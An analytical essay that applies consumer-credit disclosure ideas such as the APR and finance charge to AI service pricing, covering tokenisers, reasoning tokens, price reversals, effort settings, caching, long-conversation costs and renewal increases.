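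Buyers can also pay for use they never get. OpenAI's prepaid credits generally expire after a year, or after 180 days if bought in Japan after 13 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. Someone who buys $100 of credit and uses $80 before the rest expires has paid 25 percent more than the list price for what they used. Finally, buyers may owe tax, which Anthropic leaves out of the prices it shows for its plans.

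### A test for what to include

The definition of the finance charge can be adapted to these charges. A charge would count if the buyer pays it, directly or indirectly, as a result of using the service in the ordinary way and as the seller advertises it. Payments to another company would count if the seller requires them. The total would leave out charges the buyer would pay even without the service, extras the buyer orders separately after seeing the price, and penalties for breaking the contract, such as interest on an unpaid invoice.

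Two of the US exclusions would do harm if legislators copied them for AI services. The finance charge leaves out a credit card's annual fee, which closely resembles a seat fee because both buy access to a plan. It also leaves out charges for exceeding a credit limit, which resemble overage charges. But unlike a borrower who goes over the limit, an AI customer who exceeds an allowance hasn't broken the terms and has only used the product more. If the total left out overage, a $20 plan whose typical customer pays another $15 in overage would look cheaper than a $30 plan that includes the same use.

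The comparison with a cash purchase is still useful when a seller builds AI into another product. If an office software package costs $20 a month per person without an assistant and $30 with one, the AI service costs $10 a month per person.

| AI charge | Nearest charge in credit law | Treatment under the test |
|---|---|---|
| Seat or subscription fee | Card annual fee (out of the US finance charge) | Counts |
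| Input, output and reasoning tokens | Interest | Counts |
| Cache writes, reads and storage | Transaction fee | Counts |
| Search and other tools | Optional insurance | Counts if the model decides when to use them |
| Long-prompt surcharge | Transaction fee | Counts if ordinary use triggers it |
| Fast or regional processing | Optional insurance | Left out, unless the advertised service depends on it |
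| Overage | Over-limit fee (out of both rates) | Counts |
| Minimum commitment | Minimum monthly charge (in the US finance charge) | Counts in full |
| Expired credits | None | Count if the buyer had to buy more than the work required |
| Tax | Tax on the credit (in the EU total) | Counts for households |

Whether expired credits should count towards the total depends on the seller's minimum purchase. OpenAI's minimum is $5, so a careful buyer wastes little, and someone who buys $100 of credits and doesn't use them chose to buy that much. The case for counting expired credits would be stronger if the seller required $1,000 in advance. Tax at the same percentage on every offer would not change how the offers rank, but households have to pay it, so their total should include it. Businesses that can reclaim the tax would need a figure without it.

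In this example, a firm has 20 Enterprise seats, and its staff each send 100 requests a month to Fable 5.2. Each request is the one priced earlier at 36.3 cents, with 6,000 reasoning tokens. One request in ten has to store the shared text in the cache again, and one in four triggers a web search that returns 5,000 tokens.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Seats | $4,800 |
| 24,000 requests | $8,712 |
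| Storing text in the cache, 2,400 times | $353 |
| 6,000 searches | $60 |
| Tokens in the search results | $240 |
| Total before tax | $14,165 |

Leaving out the seat fee, as a credit card's APR leaves out the annual fee, would lower the stated cost by about a third. The search results cost four times as much as the searches themselves, so a total that included only the fee for each search would omit most of the cost of searching.

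### Hard cases

A developer can switch on web search and let the model decide when to use it. The developer has in one sense asked for the tool, as a borrower asks for optional insurance, but the borrower sees the premium before signing, while the developer doesn't know how many searches the model will make. Google charges for each query, and one question from a user can lead to several. Searches that the model makes in the course of ordinary work should therefore count towards the total. Sellers might object that this makes a model that searches look worse than one that can't. They could also state the cost with search switched off, provided that they don't advertise this lower figure beside claims about what the model can do with search.

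Retries are harder because a request can fail in two ways. When a request fails for technical reasons, Google usually charges nothing, and Anthropic does not bill for a search that ends in an error. Since 13 November 2026, however, Google has charged for Gemini 4 answers longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request times out, as long as the customer can still retrieve the text. Such charges should count. If the model instead returns a wrong answer, the customer pays the full price and then pays again for another attempt.

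The EU's calculation assumes that both sides will perform as agreed. Applied to AI, that would mean assuming the model always answers correctly, which would leave out the expense of retrying after wrong answers. The American wording is a better guide because it excludes only unanticipated late payments, and a seller can anticipate wrong answers. If one attempt in ten fails and the user tries until one succeeds, a 12.3-cent request costs 13.7 cents on average. If three in ten fail, it costs 17.6 cents. Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult, since users often don't notice a wrong answer. A rule could reasonably include retries that the seller's own software makes automatically, and measure other retries only on tasks with answers that can be checked.

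A cloud company that resells a model charges its own price, which may differ from the developer's and may not show the cloud company's margin. Anthropic, for example, leaves regional prices to the partners that run its models on their own platforms. Amazon lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens on its global service, the same as OpenAI's own price, and at $11 otherwise. The extra dollar matches the 10 percent that OpenAI adds for regional processing, so no separate margin is visible. Whatever Amazon earns presumably comes out of the listed price.

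In mortgage lending, a fee the borrower pays to a broker generally counts towards the total, but a commission the lender pays to the broker does not count separately, because the borrower's interest and fees may already cover it. By the same approach, the company that bills a customer for an AI service should state the total, including any fee it adds, but would not need to reveal how much of the price it keeps.

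## Why a price per token does not show what a task will cost

Even a disclosure that includes every charge needs a comparison unit, which is the thing whose price it states. For a loan, that unit is a dollar borrowed for a year, and the APR gives its price. Dollars are interchangeable, so $3,000 from a bank buys the same car as $3,000 from a finance company, and the borrower only has to compare what each lender charges.

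Nearly all AI sellers quote a price per million tokens, but tokens from different models are not interchangeable. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found input prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, and points out that a token from a leading model differs in quality from one produced by a cheap model. Models also split text into tokens differently and need different numbers of tokens for the same job. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 3* compares the price of tokens to the price of petrol. To work out the cost of a trip from Berlin to Munich, a driver also needs to know the distance and how much petrol the car uses.

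### One text, different numbers of tokens

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers build their own tokenisers, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that their token counts differ by more than a trivial amount. A common rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, but the actual length depends on the tokeniser and the kind of text.

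A developer can also change its tokeniser between models, which changes the cost of a text even if the list price stays the same. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but it warned that the new model's tokeniser could produce up to 35 percent more tokens from the same input. The software developer Simon Willison ran one text through Anthropic's counting tool and got 5,039 tokens for the old model and 7,335 for the new one, 46 percent more. The cost of reading that text rose from 2.5 cents to 3.7 cents. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, published by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, puts the increase at 32 to 34 percent for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens and 42 to 45 percent for shorter ones. These are estimates, because OpenRouter measured each model against its own tokeniser and did not run identical texts through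 both.

Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar change, along with a temporary discount. According to Willison, the same input produces about 30 percent more tokens on Sonnet 5 than on Sonnet 4.6, and the regular input price is $3 per million tokens for both. Anthropic charged $2 for Sonnet 5 until the end of August. Input that cost $3 on Sonnet 4.6 therefore cost about $2.60 on Sonnet 5 during the promotion and about $3.90 afterwards.

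A rule could avoid this problem by requiring prices per million characters, or by naming one tokeniser that every seller must use for its disclosures. Pricing by the character would also fix the smaller problem of identical answers having different prices, which can happen because a model can produce the same word as one token or as several. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent each prompt to a model 100 times, changing only the random seed. In one example, two runs gave the same text, but one cost 7.7 percent more.

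Neither remedy would work for reasoning tokens, because users often cannot see the text. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (Nous Research, 2025) compared the characters each model returned with the tokens billed. Models with downloadable weights returned 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, which is normal for a tokeniser. OpenAI's models and some of Anthropic's returned about 0.3, because they showed only a summary of their reasoning.

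Even on a single bill, tokens have very different prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. At the model's low reasoning setting, cached input made up 90 percent of the tokens but only 27 percent of the cost, while output made up less than 4 percent of the tokens and 54 percent of the cost. The total number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to the bill, and reducing it can even raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how engineers spend tokens, cites an experiment that removed 38 percent of the tokens in the results that tools returned to an agent. The bill rose by 6.8 percent because the agent took extra steps to recover what was missing.

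### When the cheaper model costs more

A price reversal is a case in which the model with the lower list price has the higher realised cost, meaning the amount a buyer pays for a given piece of work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, measured how often this happens. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, they ran eight models on nine sets of questions, covering areas such as competition mathematics, science, programming and open-ended chat. There were 11,872 questions in all. For each model they calculated

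cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

and counted reasoning tokens as output. They then compared the models' ranking by cost with their ranking by list price, for which they simply added the input and output prices together.

One of the mathematics problems is to find the probability that a lottery player who has won a prize has won the grand prize. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both solved it correctly, with visible answers of about the same length.

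| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Total output tokens | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Output price per million tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

GPT-5.2's price per output token is 4.7 times Gemini's. If we ignore the small cost of the question, Gemini is cheaper when it uses less than 4.7 times as many output tokens. Here Gemini used 12 times as many, so its answer cost about two and a half times as much.

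The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8 percent. The comparisons covered every pair of eight models on nine sets of questions. Across all the questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527, although Gemini's list price was 78 percent lower. Claude Opus 4.6's output price was more than eight times Gemini 3 Flash's, but its reasoning cost slightly less, $605 against $626.

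To test whether reasoning tokens caused the reversals, the researchers set the cost of those tokens to zero and ranked the models again. The average number of reversed pairs per set of questions fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28, so reasoning explains about 70 percent of the reversals. Kendall's τ, which measures the agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.563 to 0.873.

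The study's design probably affected these results, partly because the models did not all run on comparable settings. GPT-5.2 ran on high reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini on medium, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off. The most extreme reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku on a general knowledge test, came from comparing a model that reasoned with one that did not. The reversal rate also varied with the type of question, from 10.7 percent on open-ended chat to 32.1 percent on the general knowledge test. Chat is probably closest to how most households use AI, so list prices may mislead them less often than the average reversal rate suggests.

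In May 2026 Chen and colleagues published a second version with 12 sets of tasks, including work by agents. Of its 336 comparisons, 32 percent were reversals. Gemini 3 Flash cost 38 percent more than GPT-5.4, although its list price was 80 percent lower. The researchers identified the number of turns an agent takes as a second cause of reversals, besides reasoning. That number could differ tenfold between models on the same task. The increase from 21.8 percent in the March version does not show that reversals became more common, because the tasks and at least one of the models had changed.

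List prices are still somewhat informative. A buyer who tossed a coin to choose between two models would pick the one that cost more to use half the time, while a buyer who chose the lower list price would have done so in a fifth to a third of these comparisons. An error rate that high would be unacceptable for an APR.

Costs also vary when the same model answers the same question again. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues ran 60 competition problems six times each on three models. On average, the run with the most reasoning tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, and in one case 9.7 times as many. The cost of a question was also hard to predict, and knowing its length hardly helped. The best of the three methods they tried, which looked up the costs of similar questions, was off by 3.1 cents on average, against 4.0 cents for always guessing the model's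 average cost.

A seller therefore cannot promise what one request will cost, but it could state an average. Runs of the same problem typically varied by 29 percent of the mean. If runs vary independently, the total for 100 problems of similar size would vary by only about 3 percent.

### Later models

There is still a gap between list price and cost for newer models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs each model on a fixed set of tests called the Intelligence Index and publishes the average cost per task. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the index and had the same list price. Anthropic has since set a lower list price for Fable 5.2.

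| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output price per million tokens | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |
| Index score | 53 | 53 |
| Output tokens per task | 27,000 | 78,000 |
| Cost of those output tokens | $1.35 | $3.90 |
| Total cost per task | $3.26 | $7.63 |

The two models have the same list prices, but Fable's tasks cost more than twice as much as Astra's. Extra output accounts for $2.55 of the $4.37 difference. The rest must come mainly from input, which grows with every step an agent takes. In one of the tests, Fable took 60 steps per task and Astra took 24.

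List prices can also rise more than the cost of a task. Astra's tokens cost 150 percent more than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its tasks in the index cost only about 60 percent more because it used fewer tokens. Buyers cannot count on such savings. Shorter answers were supposed to offset part of the higher list price of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that it cost 49 to 92 percent more in real use than its predecessor.

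Google introduced its Flash line of models, which includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, as smaller and faster than its Pro models. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of how well agents manage computing infrastructure, gave a range of models 12 tasks three times each. The full set cost $193.93 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and $57.82 on Claude Fable 5, which was also more reliable. Gemini used about 228 million input tokens and took 1,630 steps in one attempt. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, running the Intelligence Index also cost more on Gemini 3.5 Flash than on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

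Differences in list price can still be large enough to determine which model costs less for a task. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which used list prices from October 2026, a task for an agent working with data cost $8.46 on GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents on GLM, a low-priced Chinese model. No plausible difference in token use would close a gap of 150 to one. The software around a model also affects the cost. In the same paper, having several agents share a task multiplied its cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models, with no change in list prices.

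### Reasoning effort as a term of the price

Many sellers let buyers choose how much a model reasons, usually on a scale from low to high or "max". This choice changes the cost of a task even though the price per token stays the same. A task in the September index cost 82 cents on GPT-6 Astra at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis. The score of 53 applies only to the maximum setting, so a seller that quoted it beside the 82 cents would mislead buyers. The EU guards against the same problem in lending with its rule on insurance that borrowers must buy to get an advertised rate.

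Buyers who don't choose an effort level get the seller's default, which differs between companies. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the default was medium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and high for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, according to their documentation. Someone who compares the two companies' models on their default settings is therefore comparing different amounts of reasoning.

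Moon also compared two ways of requesting high effort from Sonnet 5. One set of requests asked for it explicitly, and the other did not mention effort, which according to the documentation should also give high effort. Each set covered 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, with five requests per problem. Requests that asked for high effort cost 8.0 cents on average, and those that did not cost 7.0 cents (95 percent interval for the difference, 0.2 to 2.0 cents). Moon did not detect a difference in accuracy, although a gain of almost five percentage points is still consistent with the data.

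The setting may not have caused the one-cent difference. The request for high effort came first in every pair, so Moon could not separate the effect of the setting from that of the order. The median costs were almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so a minority of expensive answers produced most of the gap.

The evidence on deliberately changing the effort level is stronger. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics, science, programming and computer administration. To separate wasted effort from useful effort, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of a programming task rose from 27 cents to $1.24, partly because the agent took almost twice as many steps.

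Turning reasoning off did not always save money. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 steps per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost about 4.6 times as much. Higher effort did not reliably give better results. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 computer administration tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight that it had solved before. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once at each setting, so some of those changes are probably chance.

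They call reasoning effort a credence good, an economists' term for something, such as car repairs, whose buyers cannot tell how much they needed even after using it. A user who pays for high effort and gets a correct answer does not know whether low effort would have been enough. The best strategy they found was to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if a check showed that the first attempt had failed. For every model, this matched or improved on the success rate of always using the highest effort, and it usually cost less, but it works only where a reliable check exists. The cost of a model can therefore depend on how its buyer uses the settings, which a disclosure would also have to specify.

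### Request, completed task or correct answer

A seller can set a price per token in advance and keep to it, and a customer can check the bill by multiplying that price by the number of tokens listed, provided the count is accurate. A seller that promised a fixed price per task would bear the risk of a task needing far more tokens than usual. This is a good reason to keep list prices per token in the contract, even if a law also requires a figure that buyers can compare.

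A price per request would be easier to understand, but a request can be anything from a one-line question to a day of programming. A failed request also counts the same as a successful one. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the model used 128,000 tokens on reasoning and returned no picture. At the list price, those tokens cost $5.12.

A seller can account for failures in the cost of a completed task by dividing its total charge for all attempts by the number that succeed. Leaving out the failures would make agents look much cheaper, since failed attempts at programming tasks cost more than successful ones, according to research cited in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*. But a task is not a standard unit either. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $3.26 per task in the September index and $6.24 in another set of the index's results, although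 both came from Artificial Analysis and used the same list prices. Costs per task are comparable only if every seller uses the same tasks, so a rule would have to choose them.

When each task is a question with a known answer, the cost per completed task is the cost per correct answer. Moon calculated this cost for all the models in the competition test.

| Model and setting | Correct answers | Cost per request | Cost per correct answer |
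|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default effort | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default effort | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5, default effort | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

In the earlier example of the 12.3-cent request, the cost per correct answer matches what a user pays by retrying only if the user can recognise a wrong answer and each attempt has the same chance of success. Neither condition is guaranteed. On one of Moon's problems, Sonnet 5 on its default setting gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, at less than a tenth of a cent each. With high effort requested, it gave cheap wrong answers and one correct answer that cost 39 cents. A buyer who kept retrying at the default setting might never have got the right answer.

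A more general weakness of cost per task is that it can ignore quality. A dollar borrowed from one lender is as good as a dollar from another, but a model that costs less per task may do worse work. Dividing by the number of correct answers only partly solves this, because it counts the money wasted on a wrong answer but not the harm that answer can do. In Moon's test, Fable 5 cost 19.3 cents more per question than Terra and answered two more of the 30 questions correctly, so each additional correct answer cost about $2.89. Fable would be the better buy for someone to whom a mistake costs more than that, even though its cost per correct answer is almost nine times Terra's. The break-even figure is very uncertain with only 30 questions, but the reasoning applies to any pair of models.

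No single figure can settle that choice for every buyer, because mistakes matter more to some people than to others. Disclosures therefore have to show the success rate next to the cost so that buyers can weigh the two themselves. Artificial Analysis already publishes scores and costs together, so this kind of disclosure is practical, at least for a specialist company. US lenders likewise state the finance charge beside the APR.

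The method doesn't work for letters, advice or conversation, where answers aren't simply right or wrong. A seller could still state what a fixed set of such requests costs at a named effort setting, but buyers would have to judge the quality themselves.

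## Charges that grow: compound interest, long conversations and renewal increases

A cost per task holds only for tasks of a given length. If an agent takes twice as many steps, the bill can more than double, and the price of the service may also rise from one year to the next. These two increases follow different arithmetic, so the term "compounding", familiar from credit interest, does not fit both. A yearly figure would need separate assumptions to show each one.

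### Interest on unpaid interest

Compounding, in the strict sense, means that a lender applies a charge to earlier charges that the borrower has not paid. Suppose a loan of $1,000 costs 2 percent a month and the borrower pays only $15 of the first month's $20 charge. Under the actuarial method, the lender adds the unpaid $5 to the balance, so the next charge is 2 percent of $1,005, or $20.10, which includes 10 cents of interest on the unpaid interest. For credit cards and other open-end credit, federal rules let lenders include unpaid finance charges in the balance when they calculate new ones, although state law may forbid it, according to the CFPB.

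If the borrower pays nothing for a year, the debt reaches $1,268, of which only $28 is interest on interest. After five years without payments, the debt is $3,281, of which $1,081 is interest on interest.

The US APR reflects compounding only when the scheduled payments include it. A $1,000 loan repaid in a single payment of $1,268 after a year has an APR of 26.8 percent. A credit card that charges 2 percent a month has an APR of 24 percent, however much interest the cardholder later leaves unpaid. The EU rate is 26.8 percent for both.

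AI bills rarely compound in this sense, because a customer who buys credits in advance or pays each invoice on time has no unpaid balance on which the seller could charge interest.

### Paying for the same text again

A long conversation becomes expensive for another reason. Software normally sends the whole conversation with every new request, because the model does not otherwise have the earlier turns. Anthropic's developer interface works this way by default, according to *Using the Messages API*. OpenAI can store the conversation so that software sends less text, but it still bills all the earlier input again at each turn. Anthropic is testing a similar feature, called message threads, in which each request contains only the new messages.

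If each step adds t tokens, step k has to read kt tokens, and n steps read

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total, as *Agentic Context Management* (2026) sets out. Take an agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each of 50 steps. Its conversation contains 100,000 tokens, which would cost 20 cents to read once at $2 per million, the input price of GPT-6 Sol. The customer pays for 2.55 million tokens, or $5.10. At 100 steps the bill is for 10.1 million tokens, or $20.20. Output costs extra, but the model generates each output token only once.

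The total cost therefore grows quadratically, so twice as many steps cost about four times as much. With compound interest, the debt grows exponentially, by the same factor in every period. At 2 percent a month, it doubles about every 35 months.

The closest equivalent in credit is a borrower who draws another $100 every month and pays the interest in full each time. At 2 percent a month, the interest is $2 in the first month and $24 in the twelfth. The total is $156 over one year and $600 over two, with no interest charged on interest.

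Short conversations are much less affected. Most requests also carry a fixed opening, such as the developer's instructions and tool descriptions, which adds the same amount at every step. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) derives how sensitive total input is to the number of steps. With a fixed opening of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 new tokens per step, 1 percent more steps adds about 1.4 percent more input in a five-step conversation and about 1.8 percent in a 50-step one. The increase approaches 2 percent as conversations get longer.

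Input token use also depends on how a customer divides up the work. Suppose someone asks 20 questions, and each question and its answer together add 500 tokens. Asking them all in one long conversation uses 105,000 input tokens, while splitting them into four conversations of five questions each uses 30,000 in total.

A surcharge on long prompts makes the cost grow faster. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts above 100,000 tokens, a length the conversation in the 50-step example reaches at its last step. Without caching, the first 50 steps would cost about 26 cents on Haiku and 100 steps would cost $4.03, almost 16 times as much. According to Anthropic, cached tokens also count towards the threshold.

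### How much caching helps

With caching, the customer pays the full price only for new input at each step. The table shows the input cost of the same example at $2 per million tokens, with cached input at either $0.20 (as on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol) or $0.10 (as on Claude Sonnet 5.5).

| Steps | Input tokens billed | No caching | Cached at $0.20 | Cached at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.22 | $0.06 | $0.05 |
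| 50 | 2.55 million | $5.10 | $0.69 | $0.45 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $20.20 | $2.38 | $1.39 |

Caching cuts the 50-step bill by 86 percent at the $0.20 price, but the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps. By the 21st step, the customer has paid as much for rereading old text as for reading new text. A 25 percent surcharge for storing new text would add 5 cents to the cached figures at 50 steps.

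These savings depend on the agent working without long breaks. Anthropic's cheaper form of caching keeps text for five minutes. On Sonnet 5.5, the input for the 50th step costs about 1.5 cents if the history is still in the cache. If the cache has expired, the software has to store all 100,000 tokens again, which costs 25 cents.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much caching saved on agents that answered research questions by searching the web. They ran 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method, with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions. Caching lowered costs by about 80 percent on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 28 to 41 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the saving came from caching the instructions, and caching the conversation as well made little difference. The agents had unusually long instructions compared with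 their conversations, so the result may not hold for agents that run for a hundred steps. The researchers also filled the cache beforehand and recorded that cost separately, so the reported savings are probably slightly larger than a new customer would get.

Software can instead shorten the history by replacing old turns with a summary. If it keeps the input at a fixed size, the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But a cache works only if the beginning of the new request exactly matches the stored text, so after each new summary the model must process at least part of the history again at the higher price.

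### What agents actually use

Measurements fit the formula fairly well. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tests agents that identify a location by moving through images of it. On one of its tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's median input rose from 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the 40th, and a median attempt used 649,000 input tokens. If input had risen steadily between those two values over 40 steps, the total would have been 674,000.

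In the largest study of coding agents, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real programming problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, mostly because they kept rereading their own history. The researchers call the growth in input "exponential", but the process they describe, in which each round adds material and resends everything, produces quadratic growth.

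In the bills for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work, although an output token cost 50 times as much as a cached input token at list price.

When the same model worked on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rates levelled off above a moderate cost, and in the expensive runs agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

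Neither people nor models could predict the cost well. Experts had estimated how long a programmer would need for each problem, but about 7 percent of the problems they rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When the researchers asked the models to forecast their own token use, the forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model's were too low. A seller that relied on the models' forecasts would understate its costs, so a disclosure should use measured averages.

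It is less certain how steeply costs rise with the number of steps. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published runs by coding agents, most of them between about 50 and 150 steps long. With near-perfect caching, 98.6 percent of the input came from the cache, and a calculation that ignored the cache discount overstated the total cost about sevenfold. With only three-quarters of the possible caching, the overstatement fell to 2.4 times. Across the runs, cost rose with the number of steps to the power of 1.23, so a run with twice as many steps tended to cost about 2.3 times as much. That is well below the four times expected if cost rose with the square of the number of steps, partly because cached text is cheap and partly because longer runs tended to have shorter tool results. The data set excluded runs that had hit a step limit, so the most expensive cases are missing.

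Sun and colleagues found a steeper rise in the charge for input alone. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from low to extra-high effort in their programming test, its calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 per task and its input charge from 17 to 60 cents. The charge rose by a factor of 3.5 while the number of calls rose by a factor of 1.9, although higher effort may also have changed how much the agent read at each step.

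### Whether a yearly figure would show it

A yearly cost would include the rereading only if it were calculated from whole conversations or tasks. If a rule instead specified 100,000 tokens of new text, a seller could truthfully state a cost of 20 cents for work that costs its customers between 69 cents and $5.10. A test that ran complete tasks on the seller's own software would include the rereading automatically. It would also need realistic pauses, because a test that ran without interruption would keep the cache full all day.

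Anthropic already publishes averages from real customers for its coding agent, Claude Code. Companies pay about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 a month, or $1,800 to $3,000 a year, and 90 percent of users stay below $30 a day. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month, or at most $720 a year. A firm that budgeted from the older figure would have paid more than twice that amount a year later. Developers may have switched to more expensive models or given their agents more work, so the increase does not show that prices rose. But it does mean that a figure based on typical use needs regular updating.

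### Price increases at renewal

Renewal increases compound because each one is a percentage of a price that already includes the earlier ones. They fall outside the strict definition of compounding, since no charge is unpaid. If a seller raises its price by 7 percent at each of three renewals, the final price is 22.5 percent higher than the original (1.07³ ≈ 1.225).

If the seat price rises by an illustrative 7 percent a year, the firm that pays $4,800 a year for 20 seats will pay $5,136 in the second year, $5,496 in the third and $5,880 in the fourth. If each increase were 7 percent of the original price, the fourth year would cost $5,808, so compounding accounts for only $72 of the $1,080 increase. Over a few years, the size of the annual increases affects the price far more than compounding does.

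A first-year figure would not show these increases. A four-year average would be $5,328, but the seller can calculate it only if the contract fixes the increases in advance. Credit law makes a similar distinction. A loan whose rate rises on a known schedule must have a composite APR covering the whole term. The CFPB recognises that payments on a variable-rate loan may later differ from the schedule used for the initial disclosure.

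Some AI price increases are scheduled in advance. OpenAI says its Ultrafast option, which processes requests more quickly, costs three times the standard rate on its GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March. A customer who starts on 1 December 2026 and uses it evenly for a year will pay an average of 5.25 times the standard rate. An estimate of the yearly cost based on the starting price would be 43 percent too low.

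Sellers also change their plans. Anthropic had scheduled an increase in the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens on 1 September 2026, but later announced that it "will not occur". In the earlier comparison with Sonnet 4.6, the cost on Sonnet 5 therefore stayed at about $2.60 instead of rising to $3.90. A yearly figure calculated on 1 August with the increase included would have assumed an average price of $2.92, 46 percent too high. The end dates of promotions are also uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page listed a discount "at least through" 21 November, and the company's price list later gave the end date as 30 November.

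A rule could require sellers to include in the yearly figure any price increases they have committed to, and to state the date of each one. If a seller only has the right to raise the price, the figure would have to assume that the price stays the same. New models complicate this further because they can have lower prices. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-6 Astra, so a customer who changes models at renewal may pay less.

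### Automatic top-ups

With an automatic top-up, the seller charges the customer's card for more credits whenever the balance falls below a set level. These charges repeat but don't compound, so ten top-ups of $20 cost $200 and buy $200 of use. If the customer uses a credit card and doesn't pay it off, the interest may compound, but that interest is a cost of the card and belongs in the card's APR.

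Top-ups can still come faster as conversations lengthen. With caching, $20 at GPT-6 Sol's prices pays for the input of about 29 50-step tasks, but only eight 100-step tasks. Without caching, it does not cover the input of even one 100-step task. A customer who sees only a series of identical $20 charges may not realise that each is buying less work.

A yearly figure would include top-ups if it counted the cost of all the use in the standard workload, not just the monthly fee. If the workload costs $30 a month and the plan covers $20 of it, the customer needs $120 of extra credits a year, whether in six top-ups of $20 or twelve of $10. The size of the top-up affects only the credits left over at the end, which can be worth up to one top-up plus the balance that triggers it. The figure would not protect a customer whose use exceeds the standard workload, since the charges continue for as long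 as the agent keeps working and the customer's settings allow it.

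## Assuming a standard amount of use

A lender that opens a credit line does not know how much the customer will borrow or for how long, and usually the customer doesn't know either. If the line has a yearly fee as well as interest, its cost as a percentage depends on the amount borrowed and the length of the loan. An AI seller that charges a monthly fee with an allowance has the same difficulty, because the cost of each piece of work depends on how much of the allowance the customer uses. One way to deal with this would be to require every seller to calculate its cost for the same standard workload, a fixed description of use. Credit regulators have tried this approach and others, and they abandoned one of them.

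### The EU's imaginary borrower

Lenders in the EU calculate the APR for a hypothetical borrower, and the annex that contains the APR equation also sets out how this borrower behaves. If customers may draw money as they like, the lender assumes that they take the whole amount immediately. For a credit card or other credit with no fixed duration, it assumes that the credit lasts a year and that the customer repays the capital in equal monthly instalments. It assumes that an overdraft of unknown length lasts three months. If the lender and customer have not yet agreed a credit limit, the lender uses €1,500, so it can quote a rate before deciding how much the customer may borrow.

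The assumed amount matters most when there is a fixed fee. Suppose a card charges 1.5 percent interest a month and a compulsory €30 fee at the start. The imaginary borrower takes €1,500 and repays it in twelve equal monthly instalments, plus interest. The EU APR is 24.4 percent, compared with 19.6 percent without the fee. A real customer who borrowed only €300 and also repaid it in twelve equal instalments would pay 47.3 percent, because the fee would be five times as large relative to the loan.

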